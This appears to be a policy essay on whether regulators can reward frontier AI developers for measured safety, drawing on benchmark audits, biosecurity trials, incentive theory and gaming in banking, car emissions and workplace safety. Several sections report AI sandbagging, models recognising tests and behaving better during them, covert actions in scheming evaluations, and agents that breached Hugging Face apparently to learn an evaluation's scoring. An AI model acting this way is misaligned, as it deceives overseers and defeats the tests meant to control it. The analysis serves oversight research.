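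OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes its later audit of SWE-Bench Pro. Software flagged suspicious tasks among the 731 public ones, then AI agents and experienced engineers checked them separately. The agents' review, in which a researcher made the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

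Some of the broken tasks rejected correct solutions because the tests required details the instructions never mentioned, and others accepted incomplete work. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, at least ten points of that 80.3% must have come from broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

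In a test of dangerous capability, a task that rejects correct answers makes a model look safer than it is. A developer hoping for a benefit would have an incentive to report faults that made its model look more dangerous, but not faults like this one, so the remaining errors would tend to favour the developer. In its audits, however, OpenAI found the faults with the help of AI agents, and a regulator could use similar agents to check a test before relying on it.

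### Whether test scores predict harm

Even an accurate score is useful only if it predicts harm. The best evidence on whether scores do this comes from biology, where researchers have compared models' performance on computer-based tests with their usefulness in a laboratory.

The models do very well on computer-based tasks. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about fixing failed experiments. According to Hindustan Times, leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review, cites a study of eight sets of computer-based tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. But scores can fall sharply when the questions become more realistic. *LABBench2* (2026), a harder version of an earlier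 biology benchmark, requires models to write their own answers and find information in files. Their accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do the physical work. Of 153 participants with little laboratory experience, 77 were randomly assigned to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models' safety filters were off, so the trial measured how much the models could help, not how safe the companies' products were.

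Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

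AI may still have helped people in the trial. So few of them finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The fourfold gain on computer tasks measures something different from success in a laboratory, but the gap is wide enough that a regulator shouldn't substitute one for the other.

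These results are also old for the field. Participants mostly used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last few weeks. No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with a 2026 model.

The newer evidence is thinner or concerns other risks. Aguirre and colleagues tested 157 people on hacking between September 2025 and January 2026, with models that included GPT-5. AI made no statistically significant difference on most measures of completing a whole attack. On the easiest attack, it raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' by 5. In November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, described a small trial with no laboratory work. Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with help from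 either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but the question is better left open because the sample was small and included one extreme result. The company's own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

Later models may also depend less on a novice to do the lab work. In a demonstration for *ABC-Bench*, an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then joined pieces of DNA. If robots become easy to hire, scores on computer tasks could predict real-world danger better than they did in 2025.

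Laboratory trials are too slow to decide whether a particular model deserves a benefit. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), reports that four new frontier models came out during the trial. Staff time was a bigger obstacle than the $1.9 million cost, because a team of four spent more than a year on it. The author proposes running a new trial about every six months to check whether people are still interpreting the quicker tests correctly. This would help a regulator, but only if the developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, and a developer can't take back model weights it has published.

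It is also unclear how much we can learn about the risk of catastrophe from even a good laboratory trial. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. The median forecast probability of a very large outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold advantage in the laboratory roughly doubled the expected risk. These are opinions, and the same people had expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks in the original trial. But they are probably right that laboratory skill is only one of several things an attacker needs.

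### What a regulator could reward now

Supporters of rewards can accept all of this and still argue, with good reason, that a regulator can tell whether one developer's defences are better than another's, or have improved since last year, without knowing the yearly risk of catastrophe. Some useful results are common enough to measure, and outsiders can check them.

Attack exercises are the best example, particularly if the regulator records more than pass or fail. Suppose a team took four days to reach a developer's model weights last year and 25 days this year. Both attacks succeeded, but the second result is clearly better. Testers can grade safeguards the same way, by counting the hours of expert work it takes to get a dangerous answer. A failure rate per attempt can mislead. If one attempt in a thousand gets through, an attacker who makes a thousand independent attempts has a 63% chance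 of succeeding at least once.

A regulator can also measure how quickly a developer reports incidents, though a legal deadline is enough to get prompt reports. Detection is harder to require by law and probably more valuable to reward. The regulator could stage 50 unannounced incidents that the developer's monitoring should catch, then count how many the developer detects. A developer that caught 45 would have a detection rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. This measure gives the developer a reason to look harder for incidents, which a count of real incidents does not.

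Rankings avoid some of the problems with absolute scores. Astra and Sol got very different marks on the two hacking tests Willison mentions, but Astra came out ahead on both. A ranking still requires testing the models under identical conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different set-ups. In the standard set-up, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, so the order is the same but the gap is much smaller.

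Detecting small differences in safety takes a lot of testing. Suppose attackers get past one developer's safeguards in 10% of attempts and past another's in 12%. With 100 attempts on each, the worse developer would score better nearly three times in ten. With 10,000 attempts on each, that would almost never happen, and AI agents could make that many attempts fairly cheaply.

The greater weakness of a ranking is that a developer can come first even if its security is poor. If a skilled team could steal the weights of all five leading developers within a month, one of the five would still rank first. The regulator could reasonably give that company a prize or a preference in government purchasing, which would encourage improvement without reducing oversight. But it shouldn't audit the company less, because ranking first doesn't show that its security is good enough.

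The table applies this reasoning to the main duties of a frontier developer.

| Duty | Result to measure | Suitable for a reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights | Time and skill an attack team needs | Yes, with repeated exercises |
| Block dangerous requests | Expert hours needed to get past the safeguards | Yes, for the kinds of attack tested |
| Fix known weaknesses | Days from discovery to a repair that an outsider has confirmed | Yes, if weaknesses are graded by severity |
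| Detect incidents | Share of staged incidents found | Yes, if the regulator stages them |
| Report incidents | Hours from detection to report | Measurable, but a deadline works as well |
| Assess dangerous capabilities | Capability score | No, but a high score can trigger extra checks |
| Prevent loss of control | No reliable measure yet | No |

Loss of control is the hardest risk to measure. OpenAI's test of whether a model stays within its permitted target covers one part of it, and the difference between 48% and 0% is probably too large to be chance. But a good score could also mean that the model had learned when it needs to comply. METR says that an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't settle whether models are just getting better at evading monitoring, because settling it requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. A regulator that rewarded good scores by reducing outside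 access would lose the best way to check whether models were evading monitoring.

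## What happens when the developer or the model can influence the score

Broken questions and small samples distort a safety score even when everyone wants it to be accurate. Once a benefit depends on the score, the developer also has a reason to improve it. It can do this by making its model safer, but it can also neglect whatever the regulator doesn't measure, choose favourable methods or cheat. The model can also improve the score by behaving better when it recognises a test.

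### Work that nobody measures

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the opponents can be right even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly, because rewarding one task draws effort away from the others.

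Their simplest case has a single task. Suppose each unit of a developer's safety work is worth 1 to the public. The regulator observes the amount of work with some random error, and pays b for each unit it observes. The best value of b is

b = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²).

Here r is how strongly the developer dislikes risk, c is how quickly the cost of an extra unit rises as the developer does more, and σ² is the variance of the error. The developer works until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which gives b/c units. The net gain to both sides is therefore

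b/c − b²/(2c) − r·b²·σ²/2,

which is the value of the work, minus its cost, minus the cost of making the developer's income depend on luck. The formula gives the b that makes this gain as large as possible.

If r·c is 1, the best b is 0.5 when the variance is 1 and 0.1 when the variance is 9. Variance is the square of the typical error, so a measure with three times the typical error justifies a fifth of the reward.

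The risk in a $50 million grant would matter little to a company with $40 billion in revenue, so r may be close to zero for a frontier developer. Under the formula, even a noisy measure would then justify a strong reward. But Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that manipulation can weaken the best incentive just as random error does. Suppose the developer can add m points to its score without making the model any safer, at a cost of m²/(2g), so faking costs less when g is larger. Without risk, the best reward is 1/(1 + c·g), which is again 0.1 if c is 1 and g is 9.

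At that reward, the developer does 0.1 units of real work and fakes another 0.9. At a reward of 0.5, it does 0.5 units of real work and fakes 4.5. A smaller reward wastes less money on faking, but 90% of the score is fake either way. To lower that share, the regulator has to make faking more expensive.

Now add a second task that nobody can measure. If the first measure has no error, Holmstrom and Milgrom's result reduces to

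b = B₁ − k·B₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a unit of measured and unmeasured work, and k is the amount of unmeasured work the developer gives up for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose the measured task is protecting model weights and the unmeasured one is preventing loss of control. If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 1.5 and k is 0.5, the best reward is 0.25. If B₂ is 2.5, the formula gives a negative number, and the regulator should not reward weight security at all, however accurately it can measure it.

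The result depends heavily on whether the two tasks compete, as they do if both need the same few engineers. But work on one task could also help with the other. For example, better logs of what happens on a developer's computers could help catch both thieves and misbehaving models. In that case k would be negative, and the regulator should pay more for the measured task than it is worth by itself.

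Homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing renovations on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that such a bonus would draw builders away from careful work, which is harder to measure. In their model of this case, the best contract pays a fixed fee, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

They also suggest grouping easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and putting the rest in another. A regulator could similarly reward results on weight security and require a minimum amount of work on loss of control. This would help, but a developer's managers decide who does which work, so they could put their best engineers on the rewarded task and fill the required hours with the remaining staff.

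### Banks that estimated their own risk

Banking regulators have long rewarded banks for low measured risk. They require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to pay. Under Basel II, a set of international rules that took effect in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate the chance that a borrower would default within a year. A lower estimate reduced the capital the bank needed for the loan.

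The rules had safeguards. Supervisors had to approve each model, and a bank first had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. The bank also had to check the model every year and adjust it if the estimates didn't match actual defaults.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested the system with German loan records from 2008 to 2012. Of 1,603 banks, 45 adopted the new approach, and those 45 accounted for about half the loans. They moved their loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. Until a portfolio moved, the bank still reported default estimates for it, but those estimates did not affect the bank's capital.

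Many firms borrowed from several banks, so Behn and colleagues could compare different banks' estimates for the same firm in the same year. Estimates that affected a bank's capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not.

The averages for all the loans these 45 banks made show the same pattern.

| Loans by the 45 banks | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
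| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer. Behn and colleagues take this as a sign that the banks knew the true risk, though they could work out interest rates for only a small part of the sample.

The gap between estimated and actual default rates was widest where a low estimate saved the most capital. For the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default risk of 0.06%, while 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates for the same firm. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

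Supervisors could easily have missed this because the problem was mostly in new lending. Banks did not cut their default estimates for existing loans when a portfolio moved to the new rules. For loans made in the year after the reform, banks' estimates understated 2009 defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than for loans made in the year before it. The models had looked sound at approval but became less accurate once capital requirements depended on them.

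Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. Loan officers may have left out unfavourable judgements, such as doubts about a firm's managers. Some of the error could have been innocent. If five banks assess a borrower and the most optimistic one offers the best terms, that bank wins the customer and only its estimate enters the records. The interest rates make it less likely that all of the error was innocent.

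An AI regulator would face the same problem if it approved a developer's testing method and gave lighter audits for good results. The developer could follow the method and still make many small choices in its own favour. It would help if the regulator ran the tests itself, but perhaps less than the regulator hoped. Behn and colleagues doubt that supervisors' own models would have solved the banks' problem, because banks would have adapted to those too.

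The regulator would also find the error harder to detect. Behn and colleagues had 237,985 yearly observations of loans under the new approach, and thousands of defaults to compare with the estimates. Frontier AI has no similar record of catastrophes, so an estimate ten times too low could go unnoticed for decades.

Later banking rules, known as Basel III, limit how low a bank's default estimates can go and how much the bank can reduce its required capital by using its own models. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, see advantages in simpler measures such as the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets without adjusting for their risk. The equivalent for frontier AI would be a set of duties that apply regardless of a developer's score, so excellent results might reduce the number of audits but could not eliminate them.

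### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which harm people's health.

Volkswagen's software could easily recognise the official emissions test because the test always followed the same procedure. The software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. On a laboratory's rollers, a car can run at motorway speed while nobody turns the wheel, which hardly ever happens on a road.

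American law already banned such software. Muncrief, German and Schultz (2016) explain that the US definition of a "defeat device" covers, with some exceptions, equipment that makes emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet. The ban didn't help while regulators tested cars only in the conditions that Volkswagen had prepared for. Daly and Krisher (2015) report that Volkswagen used the software to fool the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for seven years.

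Outside researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, made the discovery possible by raising questions about the cars' emissions. Volkswagen admitted what it had done after regulators demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The full extent took longer to emerge. The first violation notice, in September 2015, covered only cars with 2.0-litre engines. In November, the EPA accused the company of using similar software in some 3.0-litre models from 2014 onwards, and Volkswagen then told the agency that every 3.0-litre diesel it had sold in the United States since 2009 had the software.

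Volkswagen later agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The threat of penalties had not stopped the company, perhaps because the people responsible did not expect to get caught.

The legal definition could be useful for AI because it focuses on how the controls work in normal use. A regulator could similarly bar a developer from claiming a benefit for safeguards that work in tests but not for customers, without having to prove that anyone meant to deceive. Not having to prove intent matters because an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone at the developer intending it, whereas engineers had to write Volkswagen's software.

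### Models that recognise the test

A developer can lower a dangerous-capability score by putting little effort into the tests. A model that completes a dangerous task in 10% of attempts will probably fail if testers allow one attempt, but it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A developer that wanted a low score could allow only one attempt, or give the model only the most basic software set-up.

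If the regulator used published questions, the developer could also train the model to refuse those questions and close variations of them. The model would then earn a good safeguard score while still answering the same requests when they were reworded more heavily.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to spot. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues instructed leading models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects, and the models could do so while keeping their scores on general questions. The researchers also trained models to hide what they knew about these subjects unless the user entered a password. An inspector who saw only the scores could mistake such a model for a capable assistant that knew little about weapons.

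A model may also change its behaviour when it recognises that it is being tested. The best-known evidence comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published in September 2025. They measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information. After they trained the models to reason about written principles against such conduct, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

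An outcome-linked benefit would reward that improvement generously, but part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. The training may well have made the models more honest, but the measured fall in covert actions could overstate the change.

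Developers have continued to report in 2026 that models sometimes recognise evaluations. They do so in the system cards they publish with new models, which describe safety test results. They also warn that a model may recognise an evaluation without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so testers can't rely on that reasoning to detect it.

This could mislead a regulator. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks and 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise, but behaves perfectly in the 90% of tests it does recognise. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 1%. If the next version recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.1%, even though the model still misbehaves in 10% of real tasks.

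### What a pass is worth

Gaming makes a pass less informative, even if most developers are honest. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, of which 100 are unsafe, and 95% of the safe models and 20% of the unsafe ones pass. Then 855 safe models and 20 unsafe ones pass, so 2.3% of the passing models are unsafe, compared with 10% of all the models tested. That may be low enough to justify a modest benefit for passing.

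Now suppose 80% of unsafe models pass, because developers learn how to get them through the test or the models learn to recognise it. The passing group then contains 855 safe models and 80 unsafe ones, so 8.6% are unsafe, which is hardly better than choosing models at random.

The regulator would see the overall pass rate rise from 87.5% to 93.5% and might conclude that the industry had improved. It would need a second source of evidence, such as incidents in real use, to learn that the test had stopped working.

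### Fewer incidents or fewer reports

Incident counts could provide that evidence, but only if a developer doesn't lose money by reporting. Suppose a developer has 50 incidents a year and its monitoring catches 40% of them, so it reports 20. Better monitoring would catch 80%, so it would report 40. If each reported incident reduces its benefit by $1 million, the better monitoring would cost it $20 million on top of the price of the software. The developer can avoid that loss without concealing anything, by leaving its monitoring as it is.

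Employers face a similar choice over workplace injuries. *Under-Reporting of Work-Related Disorders in the Workplace* (Pransky et al., 1999) surveyed industrial workers who did similar jobs. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the previous year, although 30% had lost work time or needed lighter duties because of one. Some workers feared reprisals. Managers aimed for no reported injuries, and the companies' safety incentives seemed to discourage reporting indirectly.

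Less careful employers may also report a smaller share of their injuries. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008), in *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, compared the official injury logs of 38 construction contractors with a separate record of injuries. Contractors left out 47% of the injuries they should have logged if their employees thought the company took safety seriously, and 81% if they did not. At those rates, a careless contractor with 20 injuries would log about four, while a careful one with ten would log about five.

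These studies show that under-reporting is common, but they are weaker evidence that rewards cause it. In *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office found only two studies of how incentive programmes affected injury reporting. Neither found a relationship, but the experts it consulted still worried about programmes that reward low injury rates. Their worry seems reasonable for frontier AI, where the reward could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars and the developer controls most of the records.

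Developers disclosed several embarrassing incidents in 2026 when no such benefit was at stake. In an attack between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. METR, which investigated, concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

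Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. An AI system also accessed an Australian government portal in June, and its developer did not disclose this until months later. A regulator that awarded benefits in July based on public disclosures would have missed all of this.

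A reporting deadline shortens only the part of such a delay that comes after the developer notices the breach. If a developer takes three months to notice a breach and must report it within 72 hours of noticing, it can obey the law and still report the breach three months after it happened. There can also be good reasons to delay, such as giving the victim time to fix a weakness before others learn about it. In that case, the developer could tell the regulator privately at once and the public later.

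The 2026 disclosures suggest that developers will sometimes report serious failures even when they get no reward for it. Those developers had other reasons, including the chance that a victim would disclose the failure first. Rewarding a clean record would give developers a new reason to delay reporting, or to argue that a borderline case was not an incident.

### Making the test harder to prepare for

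The EPA responded to Volkswagen by making its tests less predictable. Bunker (2015), in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, told car makers that the agency could test any vehicle in conditions that drivers might reasonably meet, in addition to the standard tests. He did not say which conditions it would choose, so a company could no longer cheat by programming its cars to recognise a single procedure.

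An AI regulator could likewise keep its test questions secret, change them often and send attack teams without warning. It could also compare a model's behaviour in tests with a sample of its behaviour in ordinary use. A large difference would be like a car polluting far more on the road than in the laboratory. The comparison would require strict protection of customers' data and would detect only misbehaviour common enough to appear in the sample.

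Keeping a test secret doesn't prevent a model from noticing that the situation is artificial. Testers can make a test more convincing by giving the model real software and websites and a working internet connection, but then a mistake can harm real people. Anthropic's badly configured tests and OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face both show the danger. A sealed test environment is safer, but a model may more easily recognise it as a test.

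Testers with deeper access can try to recover hidden abilities by training the model further. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide abilities, then found that further training on a few good examples of the task was often enough to recover them. This is strong evidence against relying on ordinary questions alone, but the method might work less well on a model that hid abilities for its own reasons rather than because researchers trained it to.

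Testers can also look for patterns of activity inside the model that appear when it recognises a test, suppress them and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and saw somewhat more misbehaviour. The model may still recognise the test after this, because testers may suppress the wrong pattern or only part of the right one.

Outside testers have less reason than the developer to want a good result, and the Volkswagen researchers show how valuable they can be. But those researchers needed only cars that anyone could buy, whereas someone testing a frontier model through its public website can't retrain it, look inside it or remove its filters. A law that relies on outside testers therefore has to give them enough access to do these things while protecting the model's weights.

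### Making it pay to report

A regulator can also make hiding an incident more expensive than reporting it. Suppose reporting would cost a developer $20 million in lost benefits, and there is a 10% chance that someone else would discover the incident. If the developer cares only about money, it will report only if the penalty for hiding the incident is more than $200 million. With the same chance of discovery, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would outweigh only a lost benefit of less than $100,000. The regulator can raise the penalty, improve its chances of finding hidden incidents or make reporting cheaper.

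American aviation makes reporting less risky. Pilots and others can send confidential reports of unsafe events to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. If a pilot unintentionally broke a rule and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them, so other pilots can learn from a mistake without knowing who made it.

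Confidentiality would be harder to arrange for frontier AI than for aviation, which has many thousands of pilots. There are only a few frontier developers, so a technical description of an incident could easily reveal which one was involved. A regulator could still promise not to reduce a developer's benefits because of an incident that the developer promptly reported and then fixed. The promise would have to exclude reckless conduct, or a developer could take serious risks and keep its benefits by reporting and fixing the incidents that followed.

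Paying a fixed sum for each report would let a developer collect five payments by splitting one incident into five reports. It would be better to reward the share of known incidents that the developer found and reported first. A developer that reported 18 incidents, while outsiders discovered two more, would score 90%. OpenAI would have lost credit for the Hugging Face attack because the victim disclosed it first. This measure leaves out incidents that nobody discovers, so the regulator would still need to stage some incidents itself.

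## Lighter auditing as a reward: what other industries found

Lighter auditing is the easiest benefit for a regulator to give a frontier developer, because it saves both of them work. But it makes the regulator less likely to notice if the developer stops deserving it. American regulators of pollution, workplace safety, banking and nuclear power have all rewarded some firms' good records with less inspection, and their experience shows how serious this problem is.

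### Good standing as something to lose

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why so many firms obeyed pollution rules when inspections were rare and fines were small. His answer was that regulators treat a firm according to its record, so a firm that gets caught loses its good standing as well as paying the fine. In simplified form, the firm complies if

p(F + V) ≥ c,

where p is the chance of detection, F is the fine, V is the value of good standing and c is the cost of compliance.

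Suppose the fine is $1 million, good standing is worth $20 million and compliance costs $5 million. If p, the chance of detection, is 0.5, the expected loss from cheating is $10.5 million and the developer complies, although the fine alone would not have persuaded it. If good standing then brings lighter auditing that lowers p to 0.1, the expected loss falls to $2.1 million and the developer saves money by cheating. The developer complies only if p stays above 5/21, or about 24%, so the regulator could halve the chance of detection but not cut it much further.

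Employees and outside researchers can also expose violations. If they have a 20% chance of exposing one, and audits independently have a 10% chance, the combined chance is 28%. The left side is then $5.9 million, and the developer complies again. Protecting whistleblowers therefore makes lighter auditing less risky.

Mistaken findings, by contrast, weaken the incentive to comply. *Measurement error and state-dependent pollution control enforcement* (Harford, 1991) studies a regulator whose errors affect both who pays fines and who gets lighter treatment. Suppose audits catch half of all violators but also wrongly find 30% of careful developers in violation. Complying then lowers the chance of losing $21 million by only 20 percentage points. That reduction is worth $4.2 million, which no longer covers the cost of complying.

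Harrington's full model has two groups of firms, one inspected lightly and one strictly. A firm caught cheating in the lightly inspected group moves to the strict one, and a firm found complying there has some chance of moving back. Firms with low compliance costs always comply, and those with very high costs never do. Firms in between comply while they face strict inspection, then cheat once they return to the lightly inspected group.

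Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model on 114 students who played for money. Players in the lightly inspected group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50 experimental dollars. Those in the strict group faced a 50% chance and a fine of 300. In one version, compliance cost 200, and a player in the strict group who was found complying had a 90% chance of returning to the lightly inspected group.

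A player in the strict group who cheated could expect to pay 150 in fines, less than the 200 it cost to comply. But complying also brought a 45% chance of leaving the strict group, worth about 112 by the model's equations, which reduced the net cost of complying to about 88. Once the player had left, cheating cost about 60 on average, including the risk of being sent back, while complying still cost 200.

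The students behaved roughly as the model predicts. They cheated 37% of the time in the strict group and 89% in the lightly inspected one. When the chance of moving back after a clean inspection fell from 90% to 10%, cheating in the strict group rose to 49%. The prospect of lighter inspection therefore improved behaviour, but mainly among players who did not have it yet. In another version, compliance cost only 7, and players in the lightly inspected group cheated 17% of the time.

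The behavior of students playing for about $13 is weak evidence of how a large company would behave. Raymond (1999) also points out in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* that Harrington's results depend on assuming that firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. An AI regulator would not know what a safeguard costs each developer, so it could not work out how far to reduce its audits.

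It could, however, make each audit cover more time. Cason and Gangadharan describe an earlier tax experiment by Alm and others, in which an auditor who caught someone cheating then checked either their later years or their earlier ones. People complied more when the auditor looked back, because behaving well after being caught could no longer protect them. Looking back rarely works for pollution, since nobody can measure last year's smoke. But an AI developer can keep logs of its tests and of who had access to its model weights. If the law requires complete logs, an audit every second year that covers both years would lose less deterrence than one that covers only the present.

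### Factories that joined a club

The EPA ran a programme called Performance Track from 2000 to 2009. Factories and other facilities could join if they broadly complied with the law, had an environmental management system and set goals beyond the legal requirements. In return, the EPA praised them publicly, made them a low priority for routine inspections and relaxed some of their paperwork. Some could also store hazardous waste on site for two or three times the normal period.

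In *Performance Track's Postmortem*, Coglianese and Nash (2014) reviewed the EPA's screening of applicants, compared five members with similar non-members and surveyed a larger group. They found no evidence that members were top environmental performers. Members stood out mainly because they valued government recognition and sought contact with officials and neighbours. Many managers said joining was easy because they already did most of what the programme required.

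The EPA never collected the data needed to compare members with other facilities, so neither the agency nor its critics could show whether the programme had worked or whether members polluted more once inspections became less frequent. RAND's *An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track Program* (2010) gave a milder verdict of "mixed success" and encouraged the agency to keep looking for new approaches.

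The relief was also worth very little. The EPA estimated in 2004 that special treatment would save members about $700,000 in total over three years, or roughly $1,350 per facility a year by Coglianese and Nash's calculation. A facility would hardly change its behaviour to keep that amount. In a 2006 survey, regulatory incentives came last among twelve possible reasons for joining.

Coglianese and Nash doubt that a more generous programme would have grown much larger. An agency takes a political risk when it exempts firms from legal requirements, so it demands more from them in return, and fewer join. Performance Track had 547 members when it closed, a tiny fraction of the facilities the EPA regulates. An AI regulator would find it easier to recruit enough members, because it needs to persuade only a handful of companies. But it would face the same pressure to keep the benefit small or the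 entry conditions strict.

### Members that stayed in after a death

The EPA modelled Performance Track on the Voluntary Protection Programs of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety. To join, a workplace needs an injury rate below its industry's average and a good safety system, which a team of three to five people usually checks over about four days. OSHA then stops routine inspections but still inspects after a death, a serious injury or a complaint. It also reviews its top category of members every three to five years.

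GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, reports that 32 workers died at 30 member sites between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA let 17 of those sites stay in the programme until their next scheduled review. Five sites withdrew, five were given one-year conditional status, and OSHA had not yet finished investigating the other three. One site that kept its membership had three separate fatal accidents. Another kept its top rating after inspectors found seven serious violations connected with a death.

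The deaths show that members rarely lost their good standing quickly, but not that members were unusually dangerous, since the programme covered more than 885,000 workers by 2008. How readily members lose their standing matters a great deal in Harrington's theory. In the earlier example with p at 0.5, if a developer that gets caught has only a one-in-five chance of losing the $20 million benefit, the left side becomes 0.5 × (1 + 0.2 × 20), or $2.5 million, and compliance no longer pays.

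Checking injury rates did not reliably remove poor performers either. GAO found that 12% of sites had at least one three-year average rate above their industry's average. In its sample, 35% of the sites with available data had reported rates that differed from those in OSHA's own review reports. One site had reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7 cases per 100 full-time workers. Some employees told GAO that managers used the entry requirement to discourage them from reporting injuries.

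OSHA had its own reason to be lenient, because it counted members as a sign of success and so gained nothing from expelling them. Its national office set each region a target for new members, and the number of sites more than doubled in five years, from 1,039 to 2,174. After the review, OSHA ordered its regional offices to tighten their procedures (Barab, 2009, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*).

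EHS Today's *VPPPA Supports GAO Recommendations for VPP* quotes an earlier GAO report, from 2004, in which employers and employees at nine worksites described fewer injuries and better relations with OSHA. These accounts are some evidence in the programme's favour, but nine worksites cannot show what would have happened without it, and nobody had compared members' injury rates with those of similar workplaces outside the programme.

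### Sound banks with fewer examinations

Banking offers better evidence of cause and effect. American law requires supervisors to examine banks at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months if a bank is small, well capitalised and well rated. *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Rezende and Wu, 2013) compares sound banks just below the size limit with equally sound banks just above it. The limit rose from $250 million in assets to $500 million in 2006, which helped separate the effect of examinations from anything else that affects banks of a particular size.

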